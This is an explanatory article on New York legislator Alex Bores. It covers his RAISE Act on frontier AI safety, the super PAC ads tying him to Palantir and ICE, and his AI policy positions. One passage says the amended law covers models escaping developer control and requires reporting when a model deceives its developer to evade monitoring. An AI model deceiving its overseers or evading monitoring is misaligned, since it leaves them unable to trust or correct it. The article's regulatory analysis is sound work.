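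In May 2026, Bores told The New York Editorial Board that he would be the second Democrat with a computer science degree ever elected to Congress. The first was presumably Ted Lieu of California, who has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Stanford and entered the House in 2015. Jacky Rosen of Nevada, who worked as a computer programmer before winning a House seat in 2016 and a Senate seat in 2018, is harder to classify. Her bachelor's degree is in psychology, but she also has an associate degree in computing and information technology from a community college.

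If an associate degree counts, Bores would have been at least the third. If only a bachelor's or graduate degree in computer science counts, Rosen is excluded and Bores's claim holds, provided that no earlier Democrat had one. That is a reasonable definition, and probably the one most people would assume, though it has to include graduate degrees because Bores's bachelor's is in another field. Still, it would be odd to treat Rosen as less of a technologist than Bores on this basis, since she programmed for a living.

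### The bill that passed in June 2025

Once in office, Bores passed two bills on the use of AI in political ads and worked on legislation to encourage state agencies to adopt cloud computing. He introduced the much more ambitious RAISE Act in the Assembly on March 5, 2025, and State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn introduced it in the Senate on March 27. It passed on June 12, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953*.

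The bill covered frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. It also covers smaller models made by distillation, which means training a new model on a larger one's outputs, if the computing for the new model costs more than $5 million. Without that clause, a company could have avoided the bill's obligations by producing a cheap model with most of a frontier model's abilities.

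Only a "large developer", one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, had duties under the bill. Universities doing academic research were exempt. Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer would have had to:

1. Write a safety and security protocol that described its protections, its cybersecurity and its tests for dangerous abilities, and made senior staff responsible for compliance.
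2. Publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and other sensitive material, and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Officials could then ask to see almost everything the company had left out.
3. Record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records for five years after the model went out of use.
4. Put appropriate safeguards in place against "critical harm".

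Critical harm meant death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in one of two ways. Either someone used the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model did something without meaningful human intervention that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. The developer would be responsible for harm done by another person only if its own actions were a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it.

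The bill's strictest provision prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could sue for penalties or ask a court for an injunction, but private citizens could not sue under the bill.

### What Hochul signed

Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December 19, 2025, close to the deadline, to act on the bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York governors can sign a bill in return for legislators' agreement to change it afterward through "chapter amendments". Hochul first proposed replacing nearly the whole text with a version of California's AI transparency law, enacted that September. Legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed to start from the California law and add several stricter provisions.

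Hochul signed the June bill in December, but both sides had already agreed to replace it. Gounardes introduced the replacement in January as New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), which repealed the June text and put a new article in its place. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported Hochul's signature on March 27, 2026.

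| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the fullest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, plus some distilled models | Over 10^26 operations, at any cost |
| Harm threshold | 100 or more people killed or seriously hurt, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage |
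| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Where reports go | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

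The biggest change to the law was the removal of the ban on dangerous releases. Under the June bill, the state could have argued in court that a model was too risky to release. The final law instead requires large companies to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Each company chooses its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous. If it sets them too high, it can release a risky model and still comply, although it may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risks.

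The maximum penalties fell by 90%. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the final maximums as $1 million for one violation and $3 million for repeat offenses. For the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A company that cares about its reputation might worry more about being sued than about paying the fine.

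The final law also weakened the rule on reporting stolen model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. The June bill required a company to report a theft if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law counts a theft as a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign government could therefore steal a frontier model without triggering that clause until someone was hurt, and officials would probably want to know well before then.

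In some respects the final law is broader. The casualty threshold is lower, and the law covers the risk that a model will escape its developer's control. A company must report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it.

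The change from spending to revenue means lighter duties for a start-up that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training but has few sales. It would have had the full duties under the June version. It must still report incidents and publish basic information about each model. But the final law has no minimum cost for a model, so it will apply to more models as computing gets cheaper.

Bores told The New York Editorial Board that Hochul's changes "did significantly water down the bill", but that the result was still the strongest AI safety law in the country. That is a fair description when the law is compared with California's. New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most. New York also requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while California requires them to describe their "approach". Bores was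 less careful in an article for The Nation, where he wrote that the industry had "lost in Albany" and "we won", without mentioning that the ban on dangerous releases had been removed.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody can yet say how well it works. The new office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Newsday, 2026). The office opened registration for frontier developers in November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, EconoTimes, 2026).

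### What his training contributed

Bores's background most clearly influenced his choice of subject. The Cornell Daily Sun credits his software jobs with leading him to write the act, and a legislator who understood machine learning would have found it easier to argue with AI companies about the details. The influence of his training on the text itself is much harder to trace, because a bill doesn't show who wrote each clause.

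Many of the technical parts of the June bill had already appeared in SB 1047, a similar bill that California legislators passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Both bills defined the largest models by 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, required a safety and security protocol, set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Bores and Gounardes could have taken all of these provisions from the California bill without any training in computer science.

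The clause on distillation is a better candidate for Bores's own contribution. Whoever wrote it understood that the cost of training a model can be a poor guide to its abilities if the model has learned from a larger one. That is the kind of problem someone with a degree in machine learning would notice, but an outside adviser could have too. The clause is not in the final law.

An early Assembly text from March 2025, published by the New York State Senate, also would have required more of companies than the bill that passed. Companies would have had to state their safety commitments specifically enough for an outsider to tell whether they had kept them. An engineer might well insist on this, since a promise that nobody can test is of little use. Bores has said that his earlier versions were stronger than the one that passed, and the March text supports his claim.

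Gounardes sponsored both the original bill and the amendments in the Senate. The June bill listed 12 other senators as sponsors, including the Republicans George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), he argued for the bill by comparing an AI model without safeguards to a car with no seatbelts or airbags.

Outside groups also campaigned for the bill. One Assembly candidate, a former legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, says on his campaign site, Siffert for Assembly, that he "led advocacy for the RAISE Act". This is his own account, and it describes advocacy rather than drafting.

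The industry's influence is easier to see in the final wording. Technology companies lobbied Hochul for months, and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release from Gounardes, puts their spending in the millions. Much of the amended act's language follows California's law, so Bores's share of it must be smaller than his share of the June bill. The legislators did secure the 72-hour deadline, the dedicated office and the requirement for detail.

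### The industry's objections and his replies

Opponents argued that the act would slow American AI companies and add to a confusing set of state rules. Bores replied that it applied only to the largest developers and held them to promises they had already made in public. He told The Cornell Daily Sun that without a legal minimum, competition could push companies to keep lowering their safety standards.

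This is a good answer for the law as amended. According to the law's opening findings, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them provide enough information. A company that does what it has promised should have little extra to do apart from the paperwork. The answer is weaker for the bill he originally passed in June. Some companies had promised not to release models they considered too dangerous, but that bill would have let the attorney general and the courts decide what risk was unreasonable. Companies had reason to object, because no court had ever applied such a standard to an AI model.

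Bores partly agreed with critics who objected to state rules. He told The New York Editorial Board that the federal government should do most of the regulating, through one national framework. But he defended state laws, saying that states act faster than Congress and can try out policies, and that they should repeal the ones that fail. The amended act makes some allowance for federal regulation by letting the new office accept compliance with a federal rule on reporting incidents in place of New York's, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

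Lawyers have also raised constitutional objections, suggesting that the act may compel companies to speak, burden commerce between states or conflict with federal policy. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Hochul signed the act eight days later.

Bores said the final law "doesn't go far enough" and that he was embarrassed for the country that it was the strongest one. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the law after Hochul signed it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Leading the Future, though, and that group had begun its campaign against Bores before she had decided on the bill.

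## The ads about Palantir and the legal threat, November 2025 to February 2026

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on November 17, 2025, while Hochul was still deciding what to do with the RAISE Act. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation", according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). Their complaint was about the bill, and the ad about Palantir came two months later.

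Bores responded by pointing to his technical background. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, he said that if the group's backers were scared of regulation by people who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves". At a workshop on AI and journalism the same day, he said he was simply forwarding the group's announcement to his constituents.

He later admitted that the news had rattled him at first, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a Politico report. Before any ads came out, he predicted that the group would avoid AI, where he thought the public agreed with him, and attack him over something more prominent. His prediction held for the second ad but not the first.

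### The December ad on AI regulation

Think Big, the network's affiliate for Democratic races, released the first ad in early December. Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the network showed the ad to CNN first and called it and a companion ad in Texas the "opening phase" of its midterm campaign.

Think Big attacked the RAISE Act in the 42-second ad, claiming that the bill would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules", crush innovation, eliminate New York jobs and fail to keep people safe. The ad had ominous music and showed Bores's grim face over the state capitol in Albany.

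Think Big also tried to tie Bores to effective altruism, a movement that uses data to work out how charitable money can do the most good. Some of its members believe that advanced AI could threaten human survival. The ad showed a New York Times story about a fundraiser for Hochul that Bores had co-hosted and "proponents of effective altruism" had attended. It then cut to Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive who had been a major funder of the movement before he was convicted of fraud. Think Big asked in the ad whether the two men should be shaping AI safety "for our kids". Vlasto told Politico that he wanted to present Bores as an "outlier" and part of a "doomer" ecosystem.

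Most of these claims are predictions or opinions. "Patchwork" is fair to a point, since New York was adding its own rules to California's. "Crush innovation" seems exaggerated, since the bill applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. No one can test that prediction until the law takes effect in 2027. Bores did have supporters in the AI safety movement, but his only connection to Bankman-Fried in the ad was that some guests at a fundraiser shared Bankman-Fried's interest in effective altruism.

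Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on this ad, according to City & State, while the network put more than $700,000 into its Texas ad supporting Chris Gober, a conservative lawyer who had worked with Elon Musk. Television stations usually sell political ads in 30-second slots, so Think Big probably made the 42-second version mainly for the internet. Hochul was negotiating over the bill that month, so the group may have cared more about reaching politicians and reporters in Albany than voters in Manhattan.

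### The January ad on Palantir and ICE

Think Big placed its second ad on Friday, January 23, 2026. The 30-second ad ran on television and online and was entirely about Palantir and ICE. The narrator said Bores had made "hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling the tech for ICE" and, in the audio that The Ezra Klein Show later played, accused him of "powering their deportations while making bank".

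The ad flashed an image of Bores's LinkedIn page, and the narrator said that he was "running from his past", that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech" and that Manhattan was "smarter than that". Developments Today's *The Campaign Against a Former Employee* quotes another line from the ads, that Bores "should never, ever be in Congress".

Vlasto told Politico why the subject had changed. "In a Democratic primary, that's going to be a potent issue," he said, and the group would run whatever campaign was most effective. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy organization funded partly by AI skeptics, thought the two ads worked together, with the first showing other legislators what had made Bores a target and the second showing them how dangerous it was to be one.

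Some legislators did take it that way. Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, belonged to a group of about 20 technology-minded state legislators who kept in regular contact. She said many of them were watching the race and called the pressure "terrifying". But she also said it had made them want to help one another, so the ads may have made some of them more determined.

Between the two ads, on January 7, an ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Bores said that Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, was responsible for the killing, and called for her impeachment. Noem suggested that his comments could incite people to violence, according to City & State. Like most of his opponents, Bores wanted to abolish ICE, but he was trying to stand out as one of the agency's harshest critics. An ad about Palantir was an obvious way to make him look insincere.

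Federal agents killed a second person in Minneapolis, Alex Pretti, on January 24. Think Big had placed the ad the day before, so it can't have chosen the subject in response to his death, but the ad began running just as anger at ICE was growing. That weekend, Lasher went to Minneapolis to join the protests, while Bores's campaign wrote to Think Big and television stations about whether Bores had worked for ICE.

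### Checking the January ad

The first claim, that Bores made hundreds of thousands of dollars, is almost certainly true of his total pay at Palantir. His salary is not public, but over his four years and four months there, an average of about $46,000 a year would have brought him $200,000, and a data scientist at Palantir would normally earn far more. The link to ICE is misleading. A viewer would reasonably conclude that he earned the money by working for ICE, and there is no public evidence that he did. His known projects were for the Justice Department, the CDC and Veterans Affairs.

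Bores also told Wright that in leaving Palantir he had chosen principle over "my career and millions of dollars". The number of stock options he turned down is unknown. Palantir's market value has risen by more than 1,000% since 2022, so the options could well have become worth millions, but he could not have known that in 2019.

There is also no public evidence for the second claim, that he built technology for ICE. The only known inventions that name him are the patented document search systems. His campaign says ICE did not use them, but no other source confirms this.

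The dates count against "selling", though it sounds more plausible because he helped lead the company's federal business. ICE was meeting bidders for its case management system six months before he joined Palantir, so he is very unlikely to have been involved in that sale. ICE renewed the contract five months after he left. He could only have helped sell the renewal by working on it before leaving, and he says he was arguing against it at the time.

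The accusation about "powering" deportations is much stronger against Palantir than against Bores. Deportation officers could search the company's system while he worked there, but no one has shown that he worked on it, and Think Big didn't back up its accusation. It could fairly have criticized him for staying at Palantir for two years after The Intercept published evidence that deportation officers could use the company's software. For nearly a year and a half of that time, he helped lead Palantir's partnerships with the federal government. Bores would have found this less serious criticism hard to deny.

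The last claim, that ICE "is powered by" his technology, referred to the present, almost seven years after Bores left Palantir. ICE does depend on Palantir. In 2025 it paid the company tens of millions of dollars to modify a database for "complete target analysis of known populations", according to 404 Media's *ICE Just Paid Palantir Tens of Millions for ‘Complete Target Analysis’*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025) describes how Karp, who used to say he had walked away from unethical contracts, came to defend Trump's immigration policies.

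Some of what ICE was using in January 2026 was therefore work that Palantir did long after Bores left. The only support for the claim is the possibility that code from one of his projects survives in the company's shared software, and Think Big offered no evidence that it does.

Two current and three former Palantir employees told Fast Company that they considered the ad campaign opportunistic. Some thought it misrepresented Bores's record, while others said Palantir's approach to ICE had changed since he left. Some may also have been sympathetic to Bores as a former colleague.

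Bores had publicly listed his Palantir job on his LinkedIn page, which Think Big used to illustrate the job. This undercuts the claim that he was "running from his past".

### The cease-and-desist letters

Over the weekend of January 24, Bores's campaign sent cease-and-desist letters to Think Big and the television stations running the ad. Such a letter usually implies a threat to sue but has no legal force of its own.

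Bores's campaign called the claims "false and defamatory" and argued that they jeopardized his life's work and damaged his "personal and professional standing" as well as his candidacy. It also accused Think Big of buying the airtime so late on Friday that stations could not pull the ad before Monday.

The campaign's one overreach was to deny Think Big's claim that Bores had ever "enabled, worked for, or profited from supporting ICE". The evidence supports the denial that he worked for ICE. But ICE was paying Palantir while Palantir was paying him, so a lawyer for Think Big could argue that he had profited indirectly from Palantir's ICE contract.

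The letters did not stop the ad. Think Big had recorded spending $326,000 on it when City & State reported the dispute on January 26. By February 12 the figure was $1 million, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). In March, Politico mentioned the letter to the super PAC but did not report a lawsuit or any station dropping the ad.

This was the likely result, partly because of the rules for broadcasters. Stations may not censor a candidate's own ads, so they are not liable for what the candidate says in them. They don't have this protection for super PAC ads. Davis Wright Tremaine's *What to Do with Cease and Desist Letters* (2010) notes that, under a 1950 appeals court decision, a station can be liable for defamation in an ad of this kind.

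A station therefore has some reason to take a complaint seriously. But the firm also points out that most such letters rely on a 1961 Federal Communications Commission ruling about commercial rather than political advertising. A station that pulls the ad loses the revenue and offends the advertiser, so it needs a better reason than that ruling. Online platforms face even less legal risk, because federal law generally protects them from liability for what other people post or advertise.

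Campaigns send the letters anyway. In 2020, Trump's campaign demanded by letter that stations in Florida, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin pull a Democratic super PAC's ad, according to Above the Law's *Trump PAC Threatens Libel/Slander Suits Against TV Stations That Show Trump Talking* (2020). JURIST's *Trump campaign sends cease and desist letter over US super PAC’s attack* (2024) describes another letter, sent to the Lincoln Project, which Bores's opponent George Conway co-founded.

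A lawsuit would have been difficult for Bores to win. Under the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in New York Times v. Sullivan, a public official who sues for defamation has to prove "actual malice", and the Court later applied the same rule to candidates. Despite the name, the test does not depend on ill will. Bores would have had to show that:

- Think Big made a false statement of fact about him that damaged his reputation, rather than expressing an opinion.
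- Think Big knew the statement was false, or seriously doubted it and published it anyway.

Bores would have needed "clear and convincing" evidence of the second point, a higher standard than most civil cases require. "Building and selling the tech for ICE" is a statement of fact, so he could have sued over it. Think Big could have answered that he held a senior job in the business that served ICE, and that it honestly believed what it said. Bores's letter notified the group that he denied the claim, but courts don't usually treat a denial as proof that the speaker knew the claim was false.

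A lawsuit would almost certainly have lasted beyond the June primary, and Think Big's lawyers could have demanded documents and testimony about Bores's years at Palantir, including his departure. Under New York law, a court can also order someone who sues over public political speech to pay the other side's legal fees if the suit has no substantial basis.

Democratic strategist Lupe Todd-Medina, speaking generally rather than about this ad, told City & State that campaigns send these letters when an attack seems to go past gamesmanship into "outright lying". The letter did help Bores in one way, by giving reporters a reason to cover the ad as a dispute, with his denial next to Think Big's claim.

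### Vlasto's reply

Vlasto, responding for the super PACs, accused Bores of hypocrisy, saying his record "shows years spent working inside the very systems he attacks". He then returned to AI, which Think Big had left out of the ad, and accused Bores of wanting to give control of it to "Albany bureaucrats" to please his "doomer supporters".

He also demanded that Bores disclose how long he had worked at Palantir, what he had worked on and for which agencies and companies, whether ICE had used any of that work, and everything he had been paid. The length of his employment was already public, but his pay was not. House candidates' financial disclosures would not reveal it because they cover only recent income.

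It was odd for Vlasto to ask whether ICE used anything Bores had worked on, because Vlasto's group had just told viewers, as a fact, that ICE ran on Bores's technology. If the group had evidence, it had no need to ask. This doesn't prove that Think Big knew the claim was false, since the group may have believed something it couldn't document. But the question suggests that the group had inferred the claim from Bores's job title and Palantir's list of customers.

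Bores could also have answered more fully. His campaign again denied any overlap with the ICE contract, but City & State's account of the campaign's reply included no pay figure or complete list of projects. A dated list of projects would have helped him more than a legal threat, although confidentiality obligations to Palantir or its customers might have limited what he could include.

### Joe Lonsdale's money

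Bores in turn accused the people behind the ad, meaning Joe Lonsdale, of hypocrisy. "I quit their company over its ICE contract," he told Wright, and said they had profited from the contract and were using the money to attack him.

Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big, and the FEC filings support him. The table shows every contribution that Leading the Future reported for 2025 in its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). It also shows the outside gifts to the group's two affiliates that the Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) lists from the affiliates' filings.

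| Donor | Committee that received the money | Amount in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, through their firm | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| Ron Conway | Think Big | $500,000 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 |

Lonsdale Enterprises, which Lonsdale appears to control, gave about 0.5% of what the network raised that year. In January 2026 NOTUS listed Lonsdale among the "main donors" to Leading the Future, citing the super PAC, and Klein later called him one of its largest. Neither description fits the filings. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which covers the group's fundraising through March, does not list him as a donor in early 2026 either.

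Citation Needed, which tracks political giving by the technology industry, lists no gift from Lonsdale or his investment firm to Leading the Future or Think Big. This is weaker evidence, because its list also leaves out the $250,000 to American Mission.

Leading the Future gave American Mission and Think Big $5 million each on December 15 and again on February 24. These equal transfers show no sign that it gave American Mission less because of Lonsdale's gift and so had more left for Think Big.

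It was therefore true that a Palantir co-founder was backing the network attacking Bores, but nothing in the filings supports the claim that he paid for the ad. The suggestion that Palantir money was behind the campaign is wrong, since nearly all the money came from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. Lonsdale had left Palantir's staff around 2009, years before ICE awarded the 2014 contract, so he could have profited from the contract only through any shares he kept.

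Vlasto's distinction was accurate but unlikely to impress many voters. Leading the Future had used Lonsdale's name to advertise its launch, and the same people ran the whole network. The irony was also much easier to explain than the facts about Bores's projects. In February, a super PAC affiliated with Public First released an ad defending Bores and attacking the "right-wing billionaires" trying to buy the seat.

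The filings contain much less about who made the ads. Think Big paid for all its independent expenditures through one company, Lantern Production Consultants, according to the Campaign Legal Center's May 2026 complaint to the FEC. Lantern was formed in Delaware two weeks after Think Big registered. Its address was a rented mailbox in Nevada, and it had no website and no other known clients. American Mission paid a similar company formed on the same day as Lantern.

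The Campaign Legal Center alleges that both companies exist to hide the names of the real contractors, and that the super PACs broke the law by not reporting those contractors. If so, voters could not find out who had researched, written or produced the claim that ICE ran on Bores's technology. Vlasto, Think Big's treasurer, was demanding full transparency from Bores.

### Other critics and Palantir employees' donations

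Arc of Justice, a civil rights nonprofit, had criticized Bores over Palantir earlier that month, before Think Big did and before City & State published its article on his time at the company. Its president, Kirsten John Foy, argued that New Yorkers could not oppose ICE while sending people to Washington whose careers were "deeply embedded in the very machinery that sustains it". Alyssa Cass, Bores's spokesperson, replied that he agreed ICE had no place in the city, supported abolishing the agency and was already working against Trump's deportations.

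Foy's criticism is harder for Bores to answer than the ad, because it doesn't depend on Bores having worked on ICE's software. Someone who thinks no one should have stayed at Palantir after 2017 can accept Bores's whole account and still object. Foy did not respond when City & State asked whether he was working with another candidate or a PAC, so it is unclear how independent his criticism was.

Political attacks over Palantir were becoming common in New York. In a neighboring district, New Engagement PAC ran social media ads criticizing Brad Lander, the former city comptroller, for keeping the city invested in "ICE-linked Palantir".

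Bores had also taken donations from current and former Palantir employees in both of his Assembly races and his race for Congress. In October 2025, after he announced that he had raised $1.2 million on his first day, someone on X asked how much had come from people connected to Palantir. He replied that the company's employees had given $15,200, "just more than 1%" (about 1.3%). He added that the figure left out former employees, whom he could not easily search for, so the total from people with ties to the company was probably higher.

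The donations suggest that some people at Palantir still liked Bores six years after he left. The sum is too small to indicate that he depended on Palantir. Federal law allowed one person to give a candidate up to $7,000 for the primary and general elections combined, so as few as three employees could have given all of it. The donations also don't show that the company supported him, since they were personal gifts.

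In early February, Leading the Future released another social media ad, this time attacking Bores for the employees' donations, according to Politico. Lonsdale gave the group's Republican affiliate about 16 times as much as those employees gave Bores on his first day.

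## How each side used his background, March to early June 2026

Bores answered the attacks on his Palantir job by saying that he had quit over the company's ICE contract. He also argued that AI companies couldn't dismiss him as someone who didn't know what he was regulating, because he understood AI, and that the money their backers were spending against him showed that they feared him.

### From Palantir to Trump's donors

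In January and February the first part was his main reply, and Bloomberg Law called it a key part of his message. He relied on it less as the campaign went on. In late February, Bores didn't mention Palantir in *Meet the UES Candidate Running to Represent Both the UES and UWS* (Saltonstall, 2026), an interview with the neighborhood news site West Side Rag. He said the country should "abolish, dismantle, and prosecute ICE" but didn't add that he had once left a job over ICE. In June, he mentioned Palantir in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (Bores, 2026) only to identify Lonsdale as its co-founder.

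He did discuss the job on podcasts, with Klein in April and Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for Obama, in May. Podcasts were a sensible place for this because his defense depends on the difference between two branches of ICE and on the timing of a contract renewal, which would be hard to explain on a flyer.

The New York Editorial Board, a group of journalists who interview candidates together, interviewed Bores on May 7. Palantir came up near the end, when Nicole Gelinas asked what his goal had been in joining the company. "I was 24," he said, adding that he didn't know that he'd had "a grand goal". Gelinas replied that she'd had goals when she took jobs at 24. Bores then gave the explanation he had given Klein, that Palantir had promised to make government work.

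Bores told the board that what Palantir was now enabling was "bad for America". But when Ben Smith asked whether he would try to cut its federal contracts, he said he wouldn't single out one company. He wanted investigations of everyone involved in ICE's illegal conduct, and he wouldn't say whether Palantir in particular faced legal jeopardy. This was more likely a habit than an attempt to protect his old employer, since he had also said that morning, when discussing aid to Israel, that he was suspicious of bills aimed at a single country.

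By then Bores was talking much more about the people paying for the ads. He told the board that three "Trump mega-donors", Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman, wanted no regulation of AI and meant to punish anyone who tried to impose it. This list matches the FEC filings better than his earlier claim to Fast Company that "the cofounder of Palantir started a Super PAC" to lie about him. That cofounder, Lonsdale, was a minor donor to the network, and the filings don't show that he founded it.

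In his June article, Bores linked the attacks on him to his expertise. He wrote that the industry didn't want "someone who understands their business regulating their business". He called the spending "a credential" and compared himself to Franklin Roosevelt, who in 1936 welcomed the hatred of the rich.

Bores had given Saltonstall a different explanation in February, saying the donors were after him because he had been effective at getting a bill passed, not because his ideas were the most anti-AI. The earlier explanation is better, because Leading the Future complained about his legislation when it named him as its target. A legislator without a technical background who had passed the same bill would have been just as much of a problem for the group.

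Bores also used the spending to make a wider claim. He told the board that, in a race where everyone promised to fight Trump, he was the only candidate Trump's big donors were fighting. That was true of the AI donors, but they opposed him over AI, so their spending is poor evidence of who would do most to oppose the president on immigration or the courts.

He also told the board that members of Congress were privately watching the race, and that House Democratic leaders had "reportedly" advised candidates in marginal seats to avoid talking about AI. He repeated the claim about the leaders in the June article without "reportedly". He argued that if he won, other politicians would see that they could survive this kind of spending. When Juan Manuel Benítez asked what would happen if he lost, Bores said other members would conclude that regulating AI "will end my career" and would give friendly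 interviews instead of passing bills.

His campaign said it had never planned to center the race on AI safety and that the super PACs had forced the label on him, according to The Verge Today. Some evidence supports this. He told Saltonstall that his first priority in Congress would be a package of anti-corruption bills. When Saltonstall asked for a 30-second case for electing him, he talked about passing bills and fighting Trump and did not mention AI. The Nation (2026) described his campaign as in many ways a conventional progressive one, with strong support from organized labor. But he had published a long AI plan before he spoke to Saltonstall, and he kept adding to it.

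### What he proposed on AI

The plan, which Bores released in February, has eight main points and 43 smaller ones. In it he calls for a single national framework for AI, which Leading the Future says it also wants. He told the board that if the group meant it, "they'd be supporting me". That doesn't quite follow, because people who want a single national law can still disagree completely about how strict it should be.

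Bores's technical background is easiest to see in what he said about privacy. Ben Max asked whether it was too late to protect personal data that companies already had. Bores answered that AI is especially good at "de-anonymizing" data, or working out whom a record describes when it has no name on it. A hospital record with only a birth date, a sex and a zip code may match just one person on the voter roll, and software that can compare many large datasets will find that person quickly. Bores had spent years at Palantir connecting separate government databases, so he would have known how much a few matching details can reveal. He wanted federal rules for data brokers and early protection for data such as iris patterns, which never change and which most companies don't yet have.

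Max also asked whether strict privacy rules would lead companies to charge for services that are now free. Bores said that about 20 states had privacy laws and that no service had shut down or charged more because of them. He added that Europe's stronger law had not caused large shutdowns either. Europe supports his point less than he suggested, because Meta responded to privacy rules there in 2023 by offering a paid version of Facebook and Instagram without ads, although it kept the free one.

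On data centers, Bores proposed a bargain. An AI company could go to the front of the line for permits and grid connections if it:

- agreed to run on a very high percentage of renewable energy;
- paid for all the grid upgrades its data center needed;
- paid an additional premium toward upgrading the rest of the grid.

Bores reasoned that New York's grid is badly outdated and that taxpayers or utility customers normally have to pay for improvements. He saw an industry with almost unlimited private money that would pay to move quickly. He wanted the federal government to set the terms because companies could play one state off against another. He admitted that this was "a narrow path".

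Bores's offer of faster permits was friendlier to construction than the moratorium on new data centers that Lasher supported. The two policies could coexist, since a state might pause construction while Congress wrote the rules. Yet AI investors were spending millions to defeat Bores and were not opposing Lasher.

The "AI dividend" followed on April 20. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes it as a response to the possibility that AI will displace workers on a large scale, and as an appeal to voters' anxiety about jobs. Bores presented it as a way to share the gains if AI "dramatically increases productivity". Predicting whether that will happen takes economics as much as computer science, so his degree gave him no special authority on the question.

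Smith then asked Bores for his "p(doom)", the half-joking term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Bores wouldn't give a number. He said that if the chance was "measurable in percentage points", the federal government should be acting on it, and that arguing over whether it was 5% or 50% missed the point. He added that the median AI researcher puts the risk at 10%, which he thought was reasonable.

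The 10% figure is at the high end of what surveys have found. In the largest survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, the median was 5% or 10% depending on the wording, and the questions also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power short of extinction. His main argument still holds, because 5% would be alarming too. But if there is a real chance of extinction, his own law is a very small response, since it requires published safety plans and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. Bores himself thought the law was too weak.

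The answer also partly supported Vlasto's "doomer" label, though Bores distanced himself from the most pessimistic people in the field. He said he had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, co-written by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, with interest but disagreed with its calculations. He told the board that he used AI all the time and hoped it would help people with autoimmune diseases such as his mother's multiple sclerosis. He had canceled ChatGPT because he distrusted Chris Lehane, a political strategist OpenAI had hired, and now paid for Claude, Anthropic's model.

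His least convincing answer was about driverless cars. Smith said he had enjoyed the Klein interview but was "not totally satisfied" with what Bores said there about Waymo's driverless taxis. Bores said he had taken one Waymo, in Los Angeles, and when it rained a little, every Waymo in the city pulled over. He was stuck for 10 or 12 minutes until remote staff got the cars moving. In Manhattan, he argued, the stopped cars would block the streets. Smith pointed out that people in several cities had been using the service for years, and Bores replied that those places had very little rain and a lot of parking.

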